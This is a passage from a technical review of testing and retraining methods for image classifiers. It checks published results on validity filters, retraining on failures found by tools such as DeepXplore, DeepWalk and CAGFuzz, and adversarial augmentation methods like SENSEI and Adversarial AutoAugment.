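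The share of rejected images depends heavily on the filter. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz digits made against three networks and under 1% of those made against a fourth. PixelCNN++, another generative model that Dola and colleagues tried, rejected all the digits. Yet Riccio and Tonella's raters recognized every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed, and said that 99% still showed a 5.

Riccio and Tonella also compared two VAE filters with their raters. The filters agreed with the raters on 78% of images overall but did far worse on DeepXplore's digits. The raters agreed with one another on 93 of these digits, recognizing 75 and rejecting 18. Both filters accepted all 18 rejected digits, while one filter rejected 60 of the recognizable digits and the other rejected 65. They rejected digits that people could easily read because DeepXplore often disturbs the black background that real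 MNIST digits have. On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including six that the raters had rejected.

Neither filter checks whether an image still matches its label. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images, most of which no longer showed a 5.

A filter can also guide the search. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's score, so the program looked for images that caused a disagreement and also resembled the training data. It found 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as DeepXplore alone, and the average time per valid image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and decided which images were valid, so we don't know how many more images people would have accepted.

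Filtering reduces diversity because it removes unusual images along with broken ones. For example, the filters rejected recognizable DeepXplore digits. The retraining data may lack such unfamiliar but readable images. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a framework that combines a generative model with a pixel-level measure of perceptual quality, but notes that such testing can't guarantee safety.

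### Limits on how far an image may change

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much the new image can differ from its source. In the experiments in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, DeepTest kept an altered image only if the average squared change in its pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, was below 1,000. The paper, which presents a competing tool called DeepWalk, reports that many of the images that passed were still barely identifiable.

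Such a limit can fail for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. The limit allows 12 white pixels to turn black, which may be enough to remove the top of a thinly drawn 9 and leave a 4. But if a 1 is three pixels wide and twenty tall, moving it three pixels sideways changes 120 pixels. That exceeds the limit, although the digit is still plainly a 1.

Even a human check can miss a problem if it uses saved image files. Without an explicit check on the pixel range, 41% of DeepTest's ImageNet pictures and 77% of DeepHunter's contained values outside 0 to 255. Image software usually clips these values to that range when it saves the file, so a person who opens it sees a different picture from the one the network received.

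Strict limits on pixel changes also keep each new image close to an old one. Nearly all of DLFuzz's digit and ImageNet images still matched their labels, but Riccio and Tonella point out that such small changes add little new information.

### DeepWalk's pruning

A generative model can change an image much more, but it has difficulty when one continuous latent space covers many unrelated classes. Some points between "car" and "dog" will produce pictures of neither. The DeepWalk paper adapts a theorem about this problem, which limits the valid share α of the generated images:

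α ≤ exp(−(D ÷ 2L) · √(2 ln n))

Here n is the number of classes that the images cover, D is the distance between the two closest classes, and L is the maximum rate at which an image can change as the latent vector moves. If D ÷ 2L is 0.5, at most 34% of the images can be valid when they cover 10 classes, and at most 16% when they cover 1,000. With a single class, the limit is 100%, so DeepWalk gives the generator separate settings for each class and alters an image within its own class.

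DeepWalk also discards images from places where a small step in the latent vector changes the picture a lot. Points within one class usually have neighbors that produce similar pictures, so an abrupt change suggests that the search has left the class. The program measures this sensitivity by summing the squared rate of change of every pixel with respect to every latent number. It discards any new image whose sensitivity exceeds the highest value among the starting images.

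Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are valid and DeepWalk prunes the 50 most sensitive, 30 of which are invalid. The valid share rises from 90% to 92.6% (880 of 950), but the pruning also removes 20 valid images. The paper's theorem guarantees only that invalid images are more common among the pruned images than in the whole set.

DeepWalk pruned less than 1% of its images, which the researchers consider encouraging because it preserves diversity. But if 900 of 1,000 images are valid, pruning 10 raises the valid share from 90% to 90.9% at most. Pruning so few can't fix a set in which many images no longer show their labeled class.

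### Latent truncation

Merabishvili and colleagues studied truncation, which moves a latent vector w towards the average latent vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The vector is unchanged at ψ = 1. At ψ = 0.6, it keeps 60% of its distance from the average, so the generated pictures are more typical and more alike. The table shows how many of 25 failures people accepted, followed by the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, where a higher distance means more diversity.

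| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 / 0.194 | 20 / 0.152 | 17 / 0.143 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 23 / 0.240 | 24 / 0.166 | 25 / 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 / 0.424 | 17 / 0.383 | 16 / 0.338 |

For digits, a ψ of 0.6 nearly doubled the number of accepted images and reduced their diversity by 22%. For clothing, it reduced diversity by 31% and added only one accepted image, because most were already valid. The gain of four images on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The two raters knew the requested class and answered only yes or no, so they may have accepted more doubtful pictures than if they had chosen freely among the ten digits.

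Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ only as far as each starting vector needed. On digits, people accepted 15 of 25 images, fewer than with ψ fixed at 0.6, but diversity rose to 0.252. The search used about 11 starting vectors per accepted image, compared with 23 at the fixed value and 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, this method did no better than leaving truncation off, with 13 accepted images and a diversity of 0.421.

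### Checking the failures by hand

Human checking is most useful among the failures, because wrong labels collect there. In the example with 1,000 images, an engineer who inspects the 145 failures can remove all 50 mislabeled images. This leaves 95 valid failures for retraining and corrects the measured accuracy to 855 out of 950, or 90%. In a real set, the engineer should also check a sample of the apparent successes. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the classifier still answers "5", the program counts a real error as a correct answer.

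Wrong labels that have already entered the training data are harder to find. Pei and colleagues tested one method by relabeling 30% of the 9s in MNIST as 1s and training one network on the correct labels and another on the corrupted ones. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the wrong labels, though the figure doesn't show how many correct labels the search flagged by mistake. An engineer who has kept the model from before retraining could use it as the first network if its training labels were correct.

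## Retraining once on the failures that a testing tool found

A testing tool produces a set of labeled images, many or all of which the classifier gets wrong. The simplest way to use them is to add them to the training data, retrain the classifier once and test it again. In published experiments, the resulting change in measured accuracy ranged from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of almost 38. Much of this variation arises because some researchers tested the retrained classifiers on ordinary images, while others included altered ones.

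### Old or new weights, failures alone or mixed

Before retraining, the developer decides whether to start from the network's old weights, and whether to train on the failures alone or mix them with the original training set. Starting from the old weights saves time because the network already classifies most images correctly. If the training data contain only failures, mistakes on ordinary images don't add to the loss, so a weight change that makes the network classify ten foggy traffic signs correctly but misclassify a hundred clear ones would still lower the loss.

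When failures are mixed with the original images, even a few can influence the weights, because their losses are high. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 on 60,000 original images and 4.6 on 100 failures. The failures make up 0.17% of the images, but they contribute 460 of the total loss of 6,460, or about 7%.

*Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* compares three combinations of these choices on German traffic signs and on Intel's six-class collection of natural scenes. The researchers used FGSM to alter 5,000 training signs and 3,000 training scenes. Adding the altered images brought the training sets to 36,366 and 14,224 images. Their test sets contained every original test image and an FGSM version of it.

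| Retraining method | Traffic signs | Natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.9% | 47.7% |
| New weights, original and altered images | 96.7% | 71.5% |
| Old weights, original and altered images | 95.3% | 69.5% |
| Old weights, altered images only | 89.8% | 64.8% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the methods work. For each method, the researchers tried four ways of ordering the images and 20 different amounts of data, and the table gives the best of the 80 results. They chose the best result using the same test images that they used to calculate the final score.

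They recommend keeping the old weights and mixing the data, because this needs fewer images. The traffic-sign network reached 95.3% with 14,400 images, while the best network with new weights used all 36,366. On the natural scenes the difference was small, at 11,900 images compared with 13,300.

Retraining on altered images alone worked better than retraining on the mixture when both methods used the same number of images. With at most 5,000 signs, the network scored 89.8% after retraining on altered signs and 86.0% after retraining on the mixture. But half of the test images were also altered, which favors a network retrained only on altered images.

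The combined score also doesn't show what happened to accuracy on the original images. With equal numbers of original and altered test images, the score m is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. Accuracy on the altered half can't exceed 100%, so original accuracy must be at least 2m − 100%. The traffic-sign network with new weights therefore classified at least 93.4% of the original signs correctly, but for the network that saw only altered signs, the minimum is 79.6%. If that network had started at 98%, it could have lost 18 percentage points on the original signs, and the published score wouldn't reveal the loss. So the comparison can't show whether mixing in the original data protects original accuracy, which is the main reason for doing it.

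Published descriptions of retraining are often too vague to classify in this table. The same paper lists DeepXplore's experiment as similar to training only on altered images, although Pei and colleagues say they added their images to the full training set. It also notes that the DeepTest paper does not specify whether the steering model started from new weights.

### Which images to add, and how many

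A developer who can't afford to train on every available image needs a way to rank them. One ranking in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* uses distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which measures how far an image is from the training images that the network treats as its class:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(u)‖ ÷ ‖α(u) − α(v)‖

Here α(x) is the list of neuron outputs that image x produces, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two such lists. Among training images with the label that the network predicts for x, u is the closest to x. Among those with any other label, v is the closest to u. If the distance from x to u is 1 and the distance from u to v is 4, the DSA is 0.25, and x is a typical member of its predicted class. If the distances are 6 and 4, the DSA is 1.5, and x is farther from its predicted class than u is from any other class.

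The ranking hardly mattered when the network trained on almost all the images. With new weights, the best traffic-sign scores were between 96.3% and 96.7% for all four rankings, including a random one. The ranking mattered more when the network kept its old weights and trained on only the 5,000 highest-ranked images of the mixture. DSA and a related surprise measure then gave 86.0%, random order gave 82.0%, and neuron coverage gave 40.0%, well below the 58.9% before retraining. The 5,000 images ranked highest by coverage may have included too few kinds of sign, since coverage favors some labels over others, but the experiment didn't test this. Computing coverage for the traffic signs also took over three hours, compared with 25 minutes for DSA.

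Pei and colleagues added far fewer images. They trained three small digit networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) on 60,000 images, added 100 failures that DeepXplore found, and retrained for five epochs, or passes through the training data. As a control, they retrained copies with 100 randomly selected images and copies with 100 adversarial ones.

Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1–3% more than the other two kinds of images did. They summarize this by saying that retraining improves accuracy "by up to 3%", which is easy to misread as a gain over the networks before retraining.

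Even so, a lead of 3 percentage points is surprisingly large for classifying MNIST digits. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that three networks of the same designs classified 98.65% to 98.93% of the original MNIST test set correctly. Such networks could gain less than 1.4 points. DeepXplore's images could lead by 3 points on those digits only if the networks started with lower accuracy or the rival images reduced it. A test set that included harder digits could also produce such a lead.

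### A steering model tested on the road it had seen

Tian and colleagues retrained a model that predicts steering angles, so they measured squared error. They added fog and rain to frames from one recorded drive. They retrained the model on a random 66% of these images together with the original training data, and tested it on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames. The average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered frames.

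The 46% improvement that Tian and colleagues report is the fall in mean squared error on the rain images. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.36 before retraining and 0.26 after, a fall of only 27%.

Randomly splitting one recording into training and test sets makes the test easy, because frames taken a fraction of a second apart show almost the same stretch of road. Many test frames therefore had a near copy in the training data. The training set could also contain the foggy version of a frame whose rainy version was in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that the retrained model could steer in fog and rain on a road it had already seen.

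The improvement on unaltered frames has the same weakness, because the model may simply have learned this road. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the errors are rounded, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.09 could be almost 0.02 or almost nothing. Tian and colleagues could have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of the road by retraining another copy on the same frames without fog or rain.

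### The rise from 77.26% to 95.96%

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) reports one of the largest gains for ordinary photographs. The tool alters an image by passing it through two generators. The first is trained to make images from one half of a dataset resemble those in the other half, and the second converts the result back. The final picture is almost the same as the original, but has small errors from the two conversions. CAGFuzz uses a pretrained network to check that the content of the two pictures still matches, and it keeps altered images that raise neuron coverage, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.

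Zhang and colleagues report that retraining raised the accuracy of their VGG-19 classifier for CIFAR-10 from 77.26% to 95.96%. They describe this gain of 18.70 percentage points as a 24.2% increase, which is the relative change.

The starting figure is the old network's accuracy on the original test set, but the paper's description of the experiment implies that the final figure is from a different set. The researchers added 65% of the generated images to the retraining data and tested on the remaining 35% together with the original test set. The old network scored 75.86% on this mixed set, so the rise when both networks are compared on it is 20.10 points.

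How much of this rise was on original photographs depends on the share w of generated images in the mixed test set. Suppose retraining left original accuracy at 77.26%, and the network classified every generated image correctly. A total of 95.96% would then require

77.26 × (1 − w) + 100 × w = 95.96

which gives w = 82%. If generated images made up less than 82% of the test set, original accuracy must have risen. At a share of 50%, for example, it must have reached at least 91.92%.

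Either possibility casts doubt on the claim that training on difficult images produced the gain. If the share was 82%, the old network must already have classified about 76% of the generated images correctly, so they were barely harder than the originals. If it was 50%, tiny alterations would have added almost 15 points to accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Such a gain is easier to believe if the original network was undertrained, because a weak network could improve with more training and more images of almost any kind. Zhang and colleagues cut VGG-19's training from 100 epochs to 50 to save computing time. Their other CIFAR-10 networks also started with much lower accuracy than the same designs had in Yang and colleagues' experiments. VGG-16 started at 86.84% compared with 92.80%, and ResNet-20 at 82.86% compared with 91.74%.

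Overlap between training and test images might also have contributed. In their experiment on finding errors, the researchers altered photographs from the original test set. If the retraining images also came from that set, the network was retrained on near copies of photographs it was later tested on.

### Failures from five tools

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* gives a more direct comparison. The researchers ran DeepWalk and four other tools for the same length of time, starting from the same training images, then retrained ResNet50 on the failures each tool found. Each cell in the table gives the number of failures, followed by accuracy after retraining.

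| Source of the failures | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 76.15% | 93.77% |
| DeepWalk, all failures | 19,679 / 83.28% | 4,073 / 94.07% |
| DeepWalk, random selection | 7,000 / 80.75% | 2,000 / 93.96% |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 / 78.86% | 2,011 / 93.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 783 / 78.32% | 40 / 93.83% |
| DeepSmart | 3,963 / 72.90% | 283 / 93.73% |
| DeepTest | 614 / 72.16% | 697 / 93.24% |

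Retraining on the failures that DeepWalk found raised accuracy by 7.13 points on ImageNet and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, although the paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 gain as around 0.5%. DeepWalk had also found the most failures. When the researchers cut its set to about the size of DeepHunter's, the ImageNet gain was 4.60 points, compared with 2.71 for DeepHunter. So the number of images explains only part of DeepWalk's lead.

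Retraining on the failures from DeepTest and DeepSmart lowered accuracy on both datasets. The researchers attribute this to damaged images, but their measurements support that explanation better for DeepTest than for DeepSmart. On two automatic measures of how closely the altered images resembled the originals, DeepTest's images scored far worse than any other tool's. DeepSmart's scored slightly better than DeepHunter's, even though retraining on DeepHunter's raised accuracy. DeepSmart alters one region of an image at a time, and these measures may miss local damage that affects a classifier.

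The researchers have another explanation for DeepHunter's small gains. Developers often rotate and shift images during ordinary training, so the network may already have learned what it could learn from DeepHunter's altered images.

Some of the change in accuracy may come from the retraining itself. TensorFuzz supplied 40 failures for CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose by 0.06 points, or six photographs in a test set of 10,000. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.17 points after retraining on 783 TensorFuzz failures and fell by 3.99 points after retraining on 614 DeepTest failures. These ImageNet changes are large for so few images, given that the tools started from 100,000 photographs. Retraining ResNet50 on those photographs alone would show how much accuracy changes without the failures.

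Accuracy on ImageNet could have risen for another reason. The researchers used a ready-made network that could choose among 1,000 labels, but their starting images came from only 100 classes, and they had reduced them to 128 by 128 pixels. If the test photographs were of the same kind, the network could have gained accuracy by learning to ignore the other 900 labels and by adapting to small images. All five tools would have shared that advantage, so the differences between them are better evidence than the 7.13-point gain.

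### Lower accuracy on original images across four datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, which had questioned the value of coverage for testing and retraining. They used handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and EuroSAT satellite images. To retrain with DeepHunter, they altered training images and added all the altered images to the training data, including those that the network still classified correctly. They also retrained networks with FGSM and PGD.

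Networks were less accurate on the original images after retraining than before (p = 0.002). If retraining had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the p-value doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost. For example, a test that counts only how many networks got worse gives p = 0.002 when ten out of ten do, whether each loses 0.1 percentage points or 10.

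The result also covers more than one kind of retraining. For FGSM and PGD, Yang and colleagues used a ready-made routine for adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on digits (where pixels range from 0 to 1) and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from the p-value alone how much of the loss came from these attacks and how much from DeepHunter's images.

### Whether failures that raise coverage are better for retraining

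Yan and colleagues found that increasing the coverage of the training data did not steadily improve the retrained network, and Yang and colleagues later confirmed this. Yang and colleagues divided one network's training set into several parts. From each part they made altered images, selected those that the network misclassified and that raised coverage, and added them to the images selected from earlier parts. This gave a series of training sets with increasing coverage. They retrained the original network on each set, but none of their quality measures improved consistently as coverage increased.

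They then changed the procedure to resemble the way developers update software:

1. Alter one part of the training data.
2. Keep the images that the current network gets wrong and that raise its coverage.
3. Add these images to the training set and retrain the network.
4. Use the new network to select images from the next part.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure with failures that left coverage unchanged. The network had misclassified the images in both sets, so this was a fair test of whether failures that raise coverage are more useful. They found no significant advantage for the images that raised coverage on any of 11 measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487).

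The experiment could have missed a small advantage. Several of the measures, such as how closely an altered image resembles its source, also describe the altered images more than the network. But this experiment gives developers no reason to spend hours computing coverage. The poor result for coverage rankings on traffic signs supports the same conclusion.

### Repairs that work for only one generator

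Yang and colleagues also found that retraining on one generator's images did not fix the errors caused by another's. Networks trained on FGSM or PGD images still failed on DeepHunter's images, and in some cases did worse on them than before. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the errors caused by FGSM and PGD either.

Yan and colleagues had suggested that training with FGSM or PGD didn't repair DeepHunter's failures because those methods can't rotate, shift or blur a picture as DeepHunter does. Yang and colleagues tested this with a version of DeepHunter that could change only contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. Training with FGSM or PGD still didn't repair its failures, so rotation and blur can't be the whole explanation.

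The remaining difference may be in the size and pattern of the pixel changes. FGSM brightens some pixels and darkens others within a set limit, whereas a brightness adjustment shifts every pixel in the same direction, possibly by much more than 16/255. Training on FGSM images does not expose a network to that kind of change.

Even when a single method generates the failures, they seem to be most useful to the network they were made for. Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet-1 on 100 digits and got an accuracy of 59%. Adding FGSM images made against LeNet-1 itself raised this to 70.6%, while images made against LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 raised it to 66.6% and 68.6%. They repeated the experiment with five other digit and photograph networks, and each gained more accuracy from FGSM images made against itself than from those made against either of the two networks it was compared with. The networks had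 very little training data, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much a fully trained classifier would improve.

When a team replaces its model, the failures found in the old model may still be useful for training the new one, but running the generator again on the new model would probably help more.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of test set explains the largest gains but not the conflicting results for accuracy on the original test data. Those results conflict most for DeepHunter. In the DeepWalk experiments, retraining on the failures DeepHunter found raised ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.77% to 93.86%. Yang and colleagues also used DeepHunter and CIFAR-10, with networks that started at 92% to 93%, but found that accuracy fell across their retrained networks. Their result combines several datasets and methods, so DeepHunter's CIFAR-10 images may not have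 caused a loss. If they did, the tool and the starting accuracy probably don't explain the difference between the two studies.

The number of altered images added to the training set could explain why the results differed. The DeepWalk experiments added 2,011 DeepHunter failures to a dataset with 50,000 training photographs. Yang and colleagues added everything DeepHunter generated. If it generated even one altered version of each photograph, half of the enlarged training set would be altered, and the network would have to fit many unusual images as well as the ordinary ones. Pei and colleagues, who reported a gain in accuracy, added only 100 failures to 60,000 images.

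Starting accuracy probably explains some of the other differences, because a network that is already close to its limit has little room to improve and can be harmed more by bad images. Retraining on failures from DeepWalk removed about 30% of ResNet50's errors on ImageNet, where it started at 76.15% accuracy, but only about 5% on CIFAR-10, where it started at 93.77%. CAGFuzz's large gain was also on a network that started with low accuracy. The results of Vekariya and colleagues fit this pattern too. Retraining raised their CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on original images but lowered that of their traffic-sign network, which was far more accurate to begin with.

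Image quality also matters, since DeepTest's badly distorted pictures lowered accuracy in the same experiments where DeepWalk's raised it. But the studies differ in several of these respects at once, and most lack a copy of the network retrained on ordinary images for comparison. A clearer experiment would use one network and one generator, check the labels, and vary only the number of failures, from a hundred to tens of thousands. For each number, it would include a copy retrained on ordinary images and report accuracy on original and altered test images separately.

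## Generating hard inputs throughout training

Retraining a network changes which inputs it gets wrong, so a stored batch of inputs it misclassified becomes outdated. Adversarial augmentation instead uses the network's current weights to generate new hard inputs throughout training.

### How a fixed batch goes stale

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) repeated the cycle of searching and retraining three times. The network was an object detector, which draws boxes around cars instead of giving the whole image one label, so the paper measured precision (the share of boxes that match a car) and recall (the share of cars that the detector finds). A program assembled the road scenes from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, so every car's position was known.

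The researchers trained the detector on 1,500 scenes and searched for others on which its precision or recall was below 75%. They used half of these failures for retraining and kept the other half for testing. In each round they tried four amounts of added data and continued with the best network. The table gives that network's precision for each round.

| Network | Original test set | Failures of the original network | Failures found after round 1 | Failures found after round 2 |
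|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.47% | 69.57% | | |
| After round 1 | 98.82% | 81.97% | 59.22% | |
| After round 2 | 99.00% | 86.45% | 82.23% | 53.08% |
| After round 3 | 99.65% | 83.77% | 80.98% | 87.91% |

After each of the first two rounds, the network did well on the old failures but badly on new ones. The search kept only failures, so how long each search took is better evidence of progress than those low scores. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50.

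Later rounds of retraining can also undo earlier repairs. With the other three amounts of added data, precision on the original network's failures was 71% to 75% after round 3, lower than after round 1. A developer who tested only on the newest failures would miss this drop.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial augmentation looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

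min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over t in T of L(f_w(t(x)), y) ]

Here f_w is the network with weights w, E is the average over training images x with labels y, and T is the set of permitted alterations. The inner step (max) searches for an alteration that raises the loss, and the outer step (min) changes the weights to lower that loss. If T includes leaving the image unchanged, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on the original image. A low worst-case loss therefore guarantees a low loss on the original training images, though ordinary training might have made that loss even lower.

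One training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search the permitted alterations of each image for one with a high loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, and work out which way to move each weight to reduce it.
4. Move the weights slightly and take the next batch.

The three-pixel classifier used to illustrate FGSM has the weights 4, −3 and 1. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), the inner step produced (0.35, 0.55, 0.05), which lowered the probability p of the correct label from 0.73 to 0.45. For this classifier, the outer step multiplies the altered image by (1 − p) and by a step size, then adds the result to the weights. With p = 0.45 and a step size of 1, the weights become 4.19, −2.70 and 1.03. The new weights raise the probability of the correct label to 0.51 on the altered image and 0.77 on the original.

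The next search would find the same altered image because none of the weights has changed sign. In a deep network, however, the worst alteration often changes during training.

The inner step takes the most computation, because solving it exactly would require checking every permitted alteration of every image. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### Training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts

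Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used random sampling to approximate the hardest rotation and shift for each image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. Each time an image came up in training, they drew ten random combinations, ran the network on all ten and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes instead of one, and it made training take about six times as long.

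Training uses random draws because following the gradient worked poorly. As an image rotates, the loss rises and falls many times, so a search that only moves uphill can stop at a minor peak. A standard CIFAR-10 network was correct on 62.69% of images after 200 gradient steps, but on only 20.13% after ten random tries. A search through a grid of 775 combinations reduced its accuracy to 2.80%.

The researchers ran the grid search separately on every trained network. In this table, the score before each slash is original accuracy, and the score after it comes from the hard set regenerated for that network.

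| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.31% / 26.02% | 92.62% / 2.80% | 75.96% / 31.42% |
| One random rotation and shift | 99.53% / 95.79% | 90.02% / 58.90% | 65.96% / 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 99.48% / 97.32% | 91.34% / 69.17% | 76.14% / 52.76% |

Compared with standard training, the worst-of-ten method raised accuracy on the original images by 0.17 percentage points on MNIST and 0.18 on ImageNet, but lowered it by 1.28 on CIFAR-10. Worst-of-ten and training with a single random alteration both use one altered version of each image at a time, so comparing them shows the effect of selecting hard images. On ImageNet, selection raised worst-case accuracy by almost 20 percentage points over random alteration.

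The random method's loss of 10 points in original accuracy on ImageNet is harder to explain. That network did better on randomly altered photographs (68.60%) than on unaltered ones, so it seems to have adapted to altered images at the expense of ordinary ones. But the worst-of-ten network also trained almost entirely on altered images and had no such loss. Original accuracy on ImageNet also depended heavily on more routine choices, falling by about 5 points without random cropping, a standard kind of augmentation.

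### A genetic search that continues between epochs

Ten random draws cover less of the search space as the number of transformations grows, and the worst-of-ten method restarts its search for each image in every epoch. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents SENSEI, a tool that carries its search over from one epoch to the next.

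For each training image, SENSEI keeps a small population of lists of transformation settings, such as "rotate by 5 degrees, shift by 2 pixels, shear by 0.1". In every epoch after the first, it creates new lists by changing one setting at random (mutation) or by joining part of one list to part of another (crossover). It then runs the current network on the resulting images, trains on the one with the highest loss, and keeps the hardest lists for the next epoch. It always applies the settings to the original image, so alterations don't accumulate.

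The researchers tested 15 networks on five datasets and measured robust accuracy, the share of images for which a network correctly labels every altered version in the test. With rotation, shifting and shearing, robust accuracy averaged 75.3% for worst-of-ten training and 79.9% for SENSEI. With zoom, brightness and contrast added, the averages fell to 59.4% and 66.0%, and SENSEI's lead grew from 4.6 to 6.6 points. The lower averages exclude the two face networks, which the researchers did not test with color changes.

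They also compared SENSEI directly with retraining on fixed failures. They trained each network on ordinary images, generated as many altered versions as SENSEI had, added the version of each image with the highest loss to the training data, and trained for five more epochs. The table gives average robust accuracy with the three geometric transformations. The last column gives original accuracy without augmentation and with SENSEI.

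| Dataset | Fixed hard images | New random images | Worst of ten | SENSEI | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 78.3% | 73.3% | 84.0% | 88.2% | 96.7% → 97.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 68.2% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 92.8% → 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 57.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% | 88.0% → 90.9% |
| Faces (IMDB) | 70.2% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 85.4% → 88.3% |
| House numbers | 68.3% | 65.6% | 75.7% | 80.2% | 93.4% → 94.6% |

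SENSEI beat retraining by 10 to 27 points. On CIFAR-10 and the face images, even training on new random alterations worked better than retraining on the hardest fixed ones, which suggests that a constant supply of new images can matter more than their difficulty. But the comparison favors SENSEI, because the retrained networks saw altered images for only five epochs. A fairer comparison would add the fixed images at the start of training and train for as long as SENSEI does.

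SENSEI raised original accuracy on four datasets and lowered it by 3.2 points on the clothing images. The four gains are weak evidence for the value of hard images, because the starting networks were trained without augmentation. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised original accuracy on all five datasets, and by more than SENSEI did on all but the traffic signs. But it barely changed robust accuracy.

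Gao and colleagues also tried guiding the search with neuron coverage instead of loss. This lowered robust accuracy by 0.35 to 3 points on four of the five datasets and made training take 50% longer. A more useful variation skips images on which the network already has a loss below 0.001 for every altered version in the population. This cut training time by an average of 25% but lowered robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 2 points.

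### Training a second network to choose the alterations

In *Adversarial AutoAugment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a second network to choose the alterations, aiming to raise original accuracy. The name comes from AutoAugment, an earlier method that trains thousands of small classifiers to find a good augmentation policy and then keeps that policy fixed. A policy is a set of five pairs of image operations, where one pair might be a rotation followed by a change of contrast. With 16 operations at 10 strengths each, there are about 1.1 × 10²² possible policies.

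The second network, called the policy network, gives a probability to each policy. In every epoch, the program draws eight policies and applies all of them to each batch, and the classifier trains on all eight versions together. The policy network then learns which policies produced high losses. It can't use the gradient of the loss with respect to its choices, because a choice between operations such as "rotate" and "invert" has no small steps. Instead, Zhang and colleagues update its weights θ in the direction

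(1 ÷ M) · Σₘ L̃ₘ · ∇ log pₘ

where M is the number of policies (eight), pₘ is the probability of policy m, and L̃ₘ is its loss relative to the other policies' losses. The update makes policies with above-average losses more likely and the others less likely. This changes the inner step. Engstrom and colleagues look for a hard version of each image, whereas the policy network looks for policies that are hard on average, so an individual image may still be easy.

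A ResNet-50 classifier trained this way had an original accuracy of 79.40% on ImageNet, compared with 76.31% for standard training. Zhang and colleagues ran controls that divide this gain of 3.09 points into three nearly equal parts. Training on eight versions of each image with standard augmentation, along with a different schedule for the size of the weight updates, raised accuracy to 77.30%. Replacing the standard augmentation with random policies raised it to 78.32%. Replacing the random policies with the trained policy network added the rest, so only about 1.1 points of the gain came from seeking out hard alterations.

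Training took 1,280 hours of processor time, compared with 160 for training a classifier once with a ready-made policy. The researchers say their method uses about one-twelfth of AutoAugment's processor time, because AutoAugment spends another 15,000 hours searching for a policy. For a developer who already has a good policy, the method would increase processor time eightfold.

They also recorded the changing policies from the ResNet-50 run and used them to train other networks. A larger ImageNet network had an error rate of 19.05% with the recorded policies and 18.68% with policies generated against that network. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding error rates were 2.45% and 1.90%, respectively. In both cases, the recorded policies did better than AutoAugment's, so alterations chosen for one network also help another, though less than alterations chosen for it specifically.

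*Adversarial AutoAugment* does not establish that the chosen policies were close to the hardest available. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) points out that the best policy changes as the classifier changes, and that learning from sampled policies adds a lot of random variation. The policy network also learns from losses averaged over a whole epoch, including some computed with weights the classifier no longer has. The controls show that the trained policies worked better than random ones, but possibly for reasons other than being the hardest.

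### AdvProp and batch normalization

Rotations and color changes are close to what ordinary augmentation already does, unlike worst-case pixel changes. Before 2019, researchers generally found that training on worst-case changes lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called AdvProp that raised this accuracy. They attributed the earlier losses to batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers.

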